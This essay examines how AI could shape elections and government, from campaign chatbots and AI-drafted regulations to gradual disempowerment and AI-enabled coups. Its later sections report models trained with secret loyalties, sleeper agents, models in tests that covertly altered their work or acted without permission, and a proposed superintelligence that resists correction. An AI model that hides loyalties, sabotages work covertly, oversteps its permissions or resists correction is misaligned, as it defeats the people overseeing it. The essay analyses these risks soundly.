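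Voters disapprove of some uses of AI in campaigns, but they may not punish parties for them. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports a survey in which Americans generally disliked AI in campaigns and disliked its use to deceive most of all. In a further experiment with 4,451 people, the researchers told some participants that one of the two main parties had used AI deceptively and told others nothing. The party's favourability did not fall significantly among its supporters or its opponents. News of deceptive use did increase support for strict regulation, including a ban on AI development. The experiments took place in 2024, and the backlash against AI in the 2026 midterms may since have made deceptive use more damaging to a party.

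Most states do not require a campaign to disclose that a bot is writing its texts. Participants in the experiments knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI, so the results don't show how persuasive an undisclosed bot would be.

### What a persuasion effect is worth in votes

Estimating the effect on an election from an experiment means multiplying the share of voters who have the conversation, the share of those voters who switch, and the share of the effect that lasts until election day.

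New Hampshire's 2016 Senate race is a good test because it was so close. About 740,000 people voted, and the Democrat, Maggie Hassan, beat the Republican, Kelly Ayotte, by 1,017 votes. Suppose one candidate's bot had texted every voter. At the 1.2 per cent rate, 8,880 people would have had a conversation with it. If one in 25 of them had switched, as in the American experiment, that would have been 355 votes, or 0.05 per cent of the total. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would have moved by 710, too little to change the winner.

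| Case | Voters who converse | Of those, share who switch | Votes switched | Change in vote share (points) | Change in margin (votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign texts everyone just before the vote | 1.2% | 4% | 355 | 0.05 | 710 |
| The same, a month before the vote | 1.2% | 1.3% | 118 | 0.02 | 237 |
| Highest reply rate, Canadian or Polish switching rate | 2% | 10% | 1,480 | 0.2 | 2,960 |
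| The opponent also texts and reaches 1% | 0.2% (net) | 4% | 59 | 0.01 | 118 |
| A chatbot that 30% of voters already consult takes sides | 30% | 4% | 8,880 | 1.2 | 17,760 |

Most of these assumptions are generous. The experiments paid people to finish the conversation, whereas people who answer a campaign's text often support its candidate already and can't be won over. Rand himself cautions that voting intentions are not votes. Ordinary campaigning gives another reason for doubt. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 49 field experiments on contact such as door-knocking and phone calls, and its best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. A chatbot may do better than a leaflet, but it has to compete with everything else voters hear during a campaign.

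The opponent's bots matter even more. If both campaigns text the same voters with similar software, most of the effect cancels out, and the remaining effect depends on which campaign reaches more people or has the better bot. Both campaigns could spend more without changing the result.

The last row of the table, unlike the others, doesn't involve a campaign. Its 30 per cent is an assumption, but people already choose to ask general-purpose chatbots about politics. Myers and Rosenbluth note that most popular chatbots aim to appear neutral, while some, including Elon Musk's Grok, explicitly reflect their owners' views. A slight lean in a widely used assistant could have 25 times the effect of a texting campaign, and a rival candidate could not cancel it out by buying more texts. This looks like the most plausible way for AI persuasion to decide an election that isn't extremely close.

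### The super PAC said to be run by AI

Hassan's narrow win in 2016 also led to the most ambitious claim so far for AI as a campaigner. Aaron Day, a libertarian activist, received nearly 18,000 votes in that race. In September 2026 he launched StarkFreedom, a super PAC, which is a committee that may spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that the group planned to spend up to $2.5 million and to use AI for its research, polling, legal drafting, campaign content and digital operations.

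The plan was to help Democrats win by promoting minor-party candidates who would take votes from Republicans. Griffiths counts four Senate races. Ballot Access News' *Aaron Day Organizes Stark Freedom PAC and Plans to Spend $2,500,000* (2026) lists six, with Libertarians in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and Constitution Party nominees in Michigan and New Hampshire. In October, Raw Story's *Spoiler campaigns deployed by political operative who cost the GOP in 2016* (2026) said the group might spend less than the full sum if its approach worked.

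A spoiler campaign needs less persuasion than an ordinary one, because a Republican who would never vote for a Democrat might still vote for a small conservative party. Each such voter changes the margin by one vote instead of two, but may be much easier to persuade. In 2016, Ayotte would have won without Day in the race if Day's voters had given Ayotte at least 1,018 more votes than they gave Hassan, a lead equal to about 6 per cent of Day's total. Griffiths points out that nobody knows how Day's voters would have voted, or whether they would have voted at all.

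In New Hampshire in 2026, polling looked less favourable to the plan. A September poll put the Democrat, Chris Pappas, at 45 per cent and the Republican, John Sununu, at 34. Day, who was not running by then, had 4 per cent, and the Constitution Party's Edmond Laplante had 2. Pappas did not need a spoiler in that poll, because he would still have led if Sununu had gained all six of those points.

The group's own account is the only evidence of how much of its work AI does. Day has managed without professionals at least once, though. When state officials kept Day off the 2026 Senate ballot for not being registered to vote in the right city, Day sued without a lawyer and used AI to help prepare the briefs. A federal magistrate judge sided with Day, as Connecticut Public's *Independent candidate gets preliminary win* (2026) reports. Day later withdrew from the race.

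StarkFreedom's AI is a tool or at most an adviser, since Day made the decision to punish the Republicans by helping Democrats. AI may have reduced the number of people needed to carry out such a decision, because one activist without a staff could once have done much less. The next step would be to let an AI system choose the races and candidates as well. A person would still have to sign the forms, because federal law requires every political committee to have a treasurer, but voters who saw the ads would have no way to tell whether a person or an AI had made those choices.

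## How decisions pass to AI while elections continue

An AI system can gain political power without being elected, because elected officials can hand it their decisions. Usually they start by asking it for advice. They then let it draft documents they used to write themselves, and as the drafts multiply, they begin to accept most of them with little checking. Eventually the people who knew how to do the work retire or lose the skill, and the government can no longer manage without the system. Throughout, ministers keep their titles and elections take place on schedule.

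### Advice and drafts

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used AI tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes him as asking what others had done and whether to think the complete opposite. Kristersson gave up very little power, since he could ignore the answers. Still, whoever supplies the options has some influence over the choice. If a human adviser had supplied them, parliament could call that person in to explain them.

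Drafting a law gives more influence than advising on it, because the drafter decides many small points that nobody later reopens. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed a short, harmless ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council did not know that ChatGPT had written it until Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, revealed this after the vote. He told the Associated Press that the proposal would never have reached a vote if he had said so earlier.

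In a more ambitious plan, the United Arab Emirates' cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025 to build AI into lawmaking and cut the time it takes by up to 70 per cent (Dubai Eye, 2025). Officials want AI to help at every stage, from the idea for a regulation through the drafting to measuring its effects, and they expect to simulate a regulation's impact before issuing it, according to the UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), published a month later. Human legislators would still approve and issue every law.

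In that design, the same system would draft a law, predict its effects and later check whether the prediction came true. A legislator who doubted the draft would have few independent figures to cite against it. Voters don't choose the Emirati cabinet, so the plan is weak evidence of what an elected government would be willing to do. But Emirati officials justify the plan by pointing to the growing number of overlapping regulations, a problem elected governments also have.

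The clearest recent case in an elected government is the US Department of Transportation's plan to write federal regulations with Google's Gemini, which ProPublica reported in January 2026. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. At a demonstration for more than 100 staff, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing a regulation and staff could do the rest. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, a process that can now take months or years. According to meeting notes, he wanted only a "good enough" rule, not even a very good one.

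In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the rule seemed to be missing. Another understood that the staff's job would become proofreading. The plan may be less advanced than it sounds. Two of the administration's technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a federal effort, and one of them attributed the claim to marketing. However, a staff member said the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

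The department wanted to write rules faster, and in about a year it had lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) finds the same pattern across the federal government, where the administration is cutting its workforce, pursuing ambitious regulatory goals and using AI to make up the difference. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations, with lawyers editing its drafts. Nobody in these accounts argues that AI would make wiser rules. Cutting staff and speeding up drafting both reduce the time a person can spend on each document.

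### How closely people check

Suppose an AI system drafts decisions on building permits, and one official has to sign 400 of them in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, the official has 72 seconds for each draft. Reading 300 words at a normal speed of about 250 words a minute takes all of that time and leaves none to open the applicant's file.

Disagreeing with the system takes longer than agreeing. If the official needs 15 minutes to write down the reasons for overruling a draft, and overrules 20 of the 400, those 20 cases take five hours. That leaves three hours of an eight-hour day for the other 380, or 28 seconds each. An official who takes errors seriously therefore has less time to find others, or falls behind colleagues who sign everything. Giving every case ten minutes would solve this, but one person could then handle only 48 cases a day. The office would need more than eight officials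 instead of one, and it probably bought the system to save on salaries.

Experiments suggest that people check less carefully when they have a machine's help, even when they have the time. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students monitored a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Some students also followed the aid's wrong advice when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

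Polish officials, who had more at stake than students in a simulator, behaved in much the same way. From 2014 Polish labour offices used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group in Warsaw, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. It blamed lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The low rate alone does not prove that nobody was checking, because a very accurate system would rarely need correcting. To find out, someone would have to decide a sample of the cases again without seeing the software's result.

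People who receive advice from software do not always follow it. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a computed risk score when deciding whom to release before trial. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the judges changed their practice at first and then drifted back to their old habits. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, studied child-welfare workers whose software had sometimes displayed miscalculated scores. The workers followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, although overruling some scores required a supervisor's approval.

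The difference probably comes more from the job than from the people. Judges run their own courtrooms and can disagree with a score without anyone's permission. The child-welfare workers also had information from the phone call and the family's records. The Polish clerks had little time and worried about their supervisors. An agency that adopts AI to save money will tend to put its staff in the clerks' position, with more cases each and less reason to read each file.

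Dependence comes later and is harder to undo. If 100 officials each sign 400 AI drafts a day, their office decides 40,000 cases a day. Deciding that many by hand, at ten minutes a case, would take about 830 officials. A government that stopped using the system would therefore have to find and train about 730 more while applications kept arriving. Few of the existing 100 might be able to train them if they had spent ten years proofreading drafts instead of deciding cases.

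### What governments need from their citizens

Governments' growing need for AI matters more if their need for people shrinks at the same time. This is the central idea of *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Jan Kulveit and colleagues ask why states serve their citizens. One reason is explicit control, meaning elections and other ways people deliberately tell the state what to do. The other is implicit control, which comes from the state's need for citizens' work, taxes and obedience. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because every state has been subject to it. They cite historical research suggesting that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers.

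Taxes are one part of implicit control. A government that relies on taxing its people's work gains when they become more skilled and productive, and loses when they stop cooperating. If AI systems do most of the work, most of the revenue will come from the companies that own them. Strikes would also lose force, because less output would depend on human workers. Pay for human work has made up about 60 per cent of US output for more than a century. On the crude assumption that a strike costs the economy the strikers' share of that pay, a strike by a third of workers would cut output by 20 per cent. If AI had reduced labour's share to 6 per cent, the same strike would cut output by 2 per cent, and a government could wait for it to end.

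Governments also depend on their people to serve as soldiers and police. They cannot treat the population too badly, because those forces may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the armed units standing by did not fire. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the number of people whose refusal matters. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post that reaches similar conclusions, calls this the most speculative part of the argument, because autonomous forces would still need people for supply and maintenance. The surveillance part is less speculative. The post cites a 2019 count in which at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance. People who wanted to seize power could take advantage of these changes, but Kulveit and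 colleagues' argument does not depend on anyone trying to.

Law is the third part. People write laws, judges interpret them and officials apply them, and at each step someone can notice that a rule makes no sense in the case at hand. AI could take over much of this work. Laws might then become so complex that citizens would need an AI system to understand them and to challenge decisions made by other AI systems.

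Oil-funded states are the nearest existing comparison to a state funded by AI profits. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and its citizens, who pay little tax, have less reason to get involved in politics and less tax to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-funded states to gradually develop the same way.

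The evidence on oil is mixed, however. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil-exporting countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing resource income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. So a state that no longer needs its people's taxes may keep its elections for a long time, especially if its institutions were already strong. But oil cannot do the work of clerks, police and soldiers. If AI can, a state could need its people even less than oil states do, and the oil comparison understates the problem.

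### Why governments would do it anyway

Governments would have ordinary reasons to let decisions pass to AI. One is competition, since a country that keeps people in charge of its defence planning may fear falling behind a rival that does not. Another is efficiency, because AI systems can work around the clock and apply a new rule everywhere at once, and may cost less than officials in the long run. A third is control, because a minister may prefer software to civil servants, who have careers to protect and may refuse an instruction on grounds of conscience. Transportation officials' interest in Gemini seems to be mostly about efficiency.

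Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment that could follow. In the first, relative disempowerment, people live well but lose influence. Crime and low-level corruption may fall, tax revenue may rise and public services may improve. Parliament still meets and politicians still formally decide, but they rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Oversight boards may still exist, but they may need another AI to check the system's reasoning.

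In absolute disempowerment, the state no longer serves people's interests, even roughly. It works to preserve itself and treats human participation as a source of delay, error or risk. Citizens live under rules they can't understand and struggle to keep basic freedoms.

Relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, matters more for elections because voters might approve of it. Under it, a government could win every election on its record. People would have little reason to object until the state's interests diverged from theirs, and by then they might have lost the means to do anything about it.

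### Voting without being able to reverse the change

A vote changes what a government does only if somebody carries out the result, and this can fail without fraud. Suppose a country has used AI for 15 years to draft its budget and decide pension claims. A new party wins an election by promising to give these decisions back to people. The new minister asks for a plan, and the only staff who can produce one use the AI system to write it. According to the plan, pensions will arrive five months late during the change. The companies that run the system pay a large part of the country's taxes, and they say they might move abroad. The minister postpones the reform, and the party loses some supporters. At the next election, every major party promises a review.

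A braver minister might have insisted, but voters could not supply the missing staff. However often they replaced the minister, the new one would get the same advice. If all the main parties used similar systems to write their programmes, voters might not even have a choice between different policies.

In a more extreme case, a government could lose a referendum on AI and carry on regardless. Today it would face strikes, unpaid taxes and uncooperative officials, and most governments would give in before it came to that. Kulveit and colleagues expect these pressures to weaken. People would still have a vote, but a government that ignored it would face fewer consequences.

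A government can reverse automation while the automated part of it is small. Poland abolished its system for sorting unemployed people in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against the way the government had set it up. The labour offices still had clerks who could interview people and judge what help they needed. The reversal came from a court case and campaigners rather than an election, which suggests that people other than voters can stop a system that goes wrong. A country that had also automated its courts could not have stopped the system this way.

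Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice what was happening and organise to stop it. They answer that the economy, culture and the state affect one another, so protecting human influence in one can weaken it in another. For example, if AI takes most people's jobs, the obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would give people money but make them dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. If citizens were given more direct votes instead, anyone who could use AI to shape their beliefs could steer the state more easily. A country that refused to use AI might protect its people's influence at home but lose ground to countries that used it.

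### Jedlička's objection

In August 2026 Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, published the most detailed criticism of this account, *Why do we need social singularity?* His main complaint is that gradual scenarios include only positive feedback, in which each loss of human influence makes the next one more likely. Real societies also have negative feedback, in which people push back when a change goes too far. He argues that leaving this out makes a society seem to slide into disaster without its members resisting.

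Jedlička's argument depends on people responding to what they believe is coming. If enough customers believe their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. A prediction can also defeat itself, because people who expect AI to make them powerless may act early enough to prevent it. "Social singularity" is his name for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect the development or use of AI, possibly before the technology reaches the threshold people fear.

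He expects people whose income depends on AI companies and people attached to AI companions to defend the technology, while people who have lost jobs or independence oppose it. The balance between the two groups would differ by country. He thinks the European Union may cope better because it has stricter AI laws and stronger social protection, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and public discussion of it. The worldwide and permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would require all these countries to reach the same outcome.

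His historical examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He concedes that the direct effects of both were often short-lived. Britain sent soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines spread. Workers later won better conditions through unions and the vote, when employers needed their labour, which is a kind of leverage AI might remove.

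Jedlička also mentions a more recent case, the 2023 strike by Hollywood screenwriters, who demanded limits on the use of AI and won some. He notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than farm labourers were. But the studios settled because they still needed writers, so while the strike is good evidence that resistance works today, it is weak evidence that it would still work if studios could manage without them.

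Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether people will resist while governments still need them. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that a government which suppresses the unrest may end up stronger. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, although Jedlička is right that they treat it briefly and mostly as something an automated security force would prevent.

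### The backlash in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave some support to Jedlička. Opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, became a campaign issue across the country, and Democrats won control of Congress. Local or state measures on data centres were on the ballot in 13 states. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures to restrict them, according to survey researchers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). An Associated Press report in KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) puts the figure at 44 of 45 completed local votes, and adds that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor supported tougher rules. Some margins were wide, as in Alhambra, California, where 82 per cent voted for a ban, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the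 Only Midterms Loser* (2026). More than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or pauses before election day.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted over tax breaks for data centres and won, although a committee funded by cryptocurrency companies had spent $55 million against Brown. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, but in this election, at least, voters concerned about their electricity bills were hard to sway with campaign spending.

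It is less clear how many seats the issue decided. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found in an early count that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records that favoured AI. But Republicans in Congress tended to favour data centres, so heavy losses for the party would have removed many such members whatever the cause. The count would be more informative if compared with the share of AI supporters among the Republicans who kept their seats. In an NBC exit poll cited in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and 33 per cent called them a major factor. The economy, high costs and corruption mattered more to voters.

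Most of this anger was not about AI making decisions. An August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo, found that 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their community. Asked to explain their opposition, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the quality of life nearby and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, says data centres represent a fear of being replaced by AI. That may be true of some voters, but the survey suggests that water, noise and bills account for more of the opposition.

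A data centre is also much easier to oppose than officials' habit of delegating decisions to AI. It has a fixed site, it needs a permit, and the neighbours can see and hear it, while the people affected by an official who signs 400 drafts a day do not see the signing. Voters in Alhambra can keep a data centre out of their city, but they have no comparable vote on whether the Department of Transportation drafts its safety rules with Gemini. Campaigners did not always connect the two issues. Ace Parsi, the candidate in West Virginia who wanted to block new data centres, was using chatbots to text voters.

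Changing the party in power may have little effect on how decisions pass to AI. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on five areas of AI policy and found that the average Republican and the average Democrat were close on four: safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed on data centres. A voter who wanted less AI in government could therefore elect a Democrat in place of a Republican and get a representative with similar views in most of these areas.

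Restricting data centres could still slow delegation by making computing scarcer and more expensive. But companies can build elsewhere. Days after the election, President Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, which suggests he took the possibility seriously. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this problem with any limit that only some places adopt.

### What each account predicts

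Neither account gives dates or probabilities, but they lead to different expectations.

| What to watch | If human influence drains away gradually | If resistance changes the path |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians who win by opposing AI | They restrict data centres and keep using AI in their own offices | They also restrict what AI may draft or decide for the government |
| Strikes and protests | They lose force as AI does more of the work | They grow as more people lose jobs or independence |
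| Differences between countries | Competition pushes governments towards the same dependence | Some governments limit AI heavily while others depend on it |
| Attempts to reverse delegation | Each year makes them slower and more expensive | They may come suddenly, after a long quiet period |

The midterms fit the right-hand column in one respect, because opposition grew quickly and politicians responded to it. They are not yet evidence for one account over the other on the remaining rows. American workers still produce most of the country's output and pay much of its taxes, and under both accounts voters in that position can win.

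The new Congress will be a better test. The gradual account will look stronger if members pass limits on data centres but ignore how regulations are drafted, and Jedlička's will look stronger if they also ask how much of a regulation a person wrote. Campaigners may force them to address that question. Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the results have emboldened advocates of AI safety, and that one of them, the former congressman Brad Carson, is likely to run for president.

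Texas offers a small example of a political decision not being fully carried out. Governor Greg Abbott, who had once wanted the state to be the centre of AI development, announced during the campaign that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that some permits were still going out, and the state shut down the automatic system that issued them, as Nazzaro and Frazin report. The state could fix the problem because people outside the government were checking and the system was simple enough to switch off. Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had called his pause a pause "in name only".

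## Who would hold power behind an elected AI

Electing an AI would leave open who governs, because several people and organizations could change what the system decides. Suppose a party wins an election by promising that an AI system will choose the sites of ten new hospitals. The company that built the system could move a site from one city to another, and so could the agency that runs it, the party, an intruder, or the system itself if it is misaligned. Voters would catch some of them much more easily than others.

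### Who could steer the system

The developer has the deepest influence, because training shapes how the system weighs everything it reads. The 2026 conference paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. Researchers can already train such loyalties into openly available models so that tests from the outside miss them. The paper also mentions a widely used model that looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4, which users caught searching for Elon Musk's posts in July 2025 because the software displayed its searches. xAI said that the model, having no opinion of its own, had searched for its company's. If training had built in the same preference, users would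 have seen only the answers. Voters would likewise see only an elected AI's decisions, such as a list of ten hospital sites, and plausible reasons for them.

The operator, the agency or contractor that runs the system, writes its standing instructions and chooses its data. If the operator left out one region's waiting lists, the system would find no need for a hospital there. Voters could catch the omission if the government published the instructions and the data. The arrests at the agency behind Diella suggest that operators can be corrupt even when the software cannot be bribed.

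The party and its human proxies decide which questions the system gets and which answers count. Language models often answer the same question differently each time, so an official could ask 20 times where to put hospitals and publish the list that put the most in marginal constituencies. A public ledger like Gaitana's would show whether the party followed the published list, but it would not show the other 19 lists unless it recorded every run.

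An intruder could break into the operator's computers or plant text in the documents the system reads. The government might find out months later or never, and would have a reason to keep quiet. The government could also blame an imaginary intruder for an unpopular decision.

A misaligned system would need no outside help to misuse its power. In Anthropic's tests, set in a fictional project at an AI company, some models secretly altered their work instead of refusing it or objecting. Several others also intervened without permission but disclosed it. Voters could not tell a secretly altered hospital list from an ordinary mistake, and officials might not be able to either if they relied on the system to explain its choices.

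An election can remove the party, and a new government can replace the operator. But the new government can change the developer only if another company offers a system that does the same job, and otherwise its ministers will get answers from the same model as their predecessors.

### One model in several offices

Governments rely on several offices as well as voters to catch abuses. A hospital contract may have to get past the ministry's lawyers, the budget office, an auditor, a competition authority and a court. Suppose each of these five offices misses one abuse in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. All five will miss the same abuse only once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). If all five instead accept the judgement of one AI model that also misses one abuse in ten, one in ten will get past all of them, even though there are formally still five checks.

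Real offices would fall somewhere between these cases, because staff would still check some things themselves. But even a small shared weakness would let many more abuses through. If the model makes every office miss the same one abuse in a hundred, and each office's other misses, which bring its total to one in ten, are independent, then about one abuse in a hundred gets past all five. That is a thousand times as many as with fully independent offices. A sixth office using the same model would hardly help.

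Those figures assume that abuses happen at random, but a contractor who learns that the model never flags payments split across two budget years will split every payment. Human offices also share weaknesses, such as loyalty to the same party, so no government's checks are fully independent. Still, five officials with different training, careers and rivalries are harder to fool with one trick than five copies of the same program.

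The US government already uses the same handful of advanced models for drafting memos and, increasingly, for national security, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest*. Current policy keeps a person in the loop for military strikes, but officials delegate more with each gain in speed and reliability. A model secretly loyal to one actor could overlook intelligence that incriminated that actor, and a second agency checking the analysis with the same model would probably miss it too. Buying from several companies would reduce the problem, although their models learn from much of the same text and probably share some errors.

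Speed also weakens checks on power. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research group Forethought, said that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that she doubts they will carry over to AI. An office that signs 40,000 AI drafts a day decides about ten million cases in a working year, so if a court takes a year to rule against the office's method, a great many decisions will have to be undone.

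### Coups that rely on AI

Someone who controls a government's AI could also use it to take power outright. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group or even one person might do this in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects are the most likely to try. Their report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and cyberattack, and could replace the soldiers and officials who can stop a coup today by refusing to take part.

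One danger the report describes is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one person. A head of government, perhaps fairly elected on a promise to cut bureaucracy, might replace officials with systems that answer only to the leader's office. The officials who might have refused an unlawful order would be gone before it came. This would be most dangerous in the army, but loyal systems in civilian offices could also help with surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of opponents.

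Another risk is hidden loyalty, in which AI systems appear to serve the law while secretly working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues see the greatest risk inside AI companies and government AI projects, because a compromised model that helps to build its successor could pass the loyalty on. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. If a government were elected to follow an AI, whoever the AI secretly served could gain much of the power a coup would bring, because parliament would already be passing whatever the system proposed.

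The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people control abilities that nobody else has. High costs already limit the most advanced AI to a few organisations, and the leader could pull further ahead once AI does most AI research. Developers can also restrict access for good reasons, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that such a model makes some kinds of coup more plausible, because fewer people are needed to cause targeted disruption.

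Tom Davidson estimates the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 per cent over 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This is a personal judgement, since there are no past cases to calculate a rate from.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and ensuring that nobody directs enough of it to stage a coup. They also want rules that stop government AI from serving a political party. Hadshar told Qureshi that some safeguards may only shift the danger. For example, a company might secretly give itself a way to disable its models if a government used them to seize power, and audits would remove that protection along with the harmful loyalties. Government oversight of AI companies makes a company coup less likely but may make a government coup easier.

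### Elections that stop mattering

Voters could lose control without any coup. In a future that Hadshar sketched for Qureshi, the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose candidates using software run by big technology companies, and the software favours people who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so campaigns are about what the state will hand out, and the candidate who promises the most wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence public opinion on questions such as whether AI deserves rights.

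Qureshi objected that Americans would never give up a vote that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar agreed and expects the vote to survive. A harder objection is that almost everyone, including some of today's elites, would lose from extreme concentration of power and so has a reason to prevent it. Hadshar replied that people have not suddenly become sensible when facing past dangers, though she also thinks AI tools might help a majority to organise faster than ever before. Her forecast of extreme concentration depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work, and she would not expect it if AI stopped improving at its 2025 level.

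In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think forecasts of this kind underestimate democratic institutions. They rely on selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by how many supporters they need. A dictator who needs a few hundred people can buy them with private favours. A leader who needs half the electorate finds it cheaper to provide things everyone can use, such as roads and education. If one company owned all the AI labour, they argue, a majority could easily elect a government that taxed, regulated or expropriated it.

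Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with oil-funded states, which supports part of the argument about lost implicit control. The original theory about those states concerned income that comes from outside the domestic economy and that only a few citizens help to collect. A state that taxed privately owned AI would still need the owners to pay, and if ordinary people owned shares in the AI, the state would need them too.

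This is a good answer if a rich company faces a government that still works. It is weaker against Hadshar's scenario, in which the companies have already influenced who can stand for election. An elected majority would also need lawyers, valuers and tax inspectors to expropriate a company. If they relied on that company's models for their work, the government would be planning the seizure with the company's own product.

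### Would superintelligence end liberal democracy?

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* makes a more drastic claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. The essay assumes that liberal democracy needs a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage. It argues that whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat any opposition, so rights and elections would last only as long as that person allowed. In its example, the head of a project at DARPA, the US military's research agency, refuses to give up the system. The president can send the army and Congress can pass a law, but neither can enforce anything. The essay argues that it doesn't matter whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the system first, and that solving alignment would not be enough to prevent this outcome.

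The essay sees two possible ways to avoid this. One is for AI to improve slowly and spread widely, so that no new generation can overpower all the copies of the previous one. A follow-up, *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, turns this into a procedure in which everyone gets an AI assistant, then a slightly improved version, and so on. A developer that kept an improved version for itself would risk a conflict it could not win. The follow-up gives the plan perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of working and prefers an international pause.

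The other option is to build a superintelligence that refuses any order to violate people's liberties. It would have to resist later changes to that commitment, so its makers could not correct a mistake in how they had defined liberty. It would also become the final guardian of the constitution, which comes close to AI rule even if people still elected governments.

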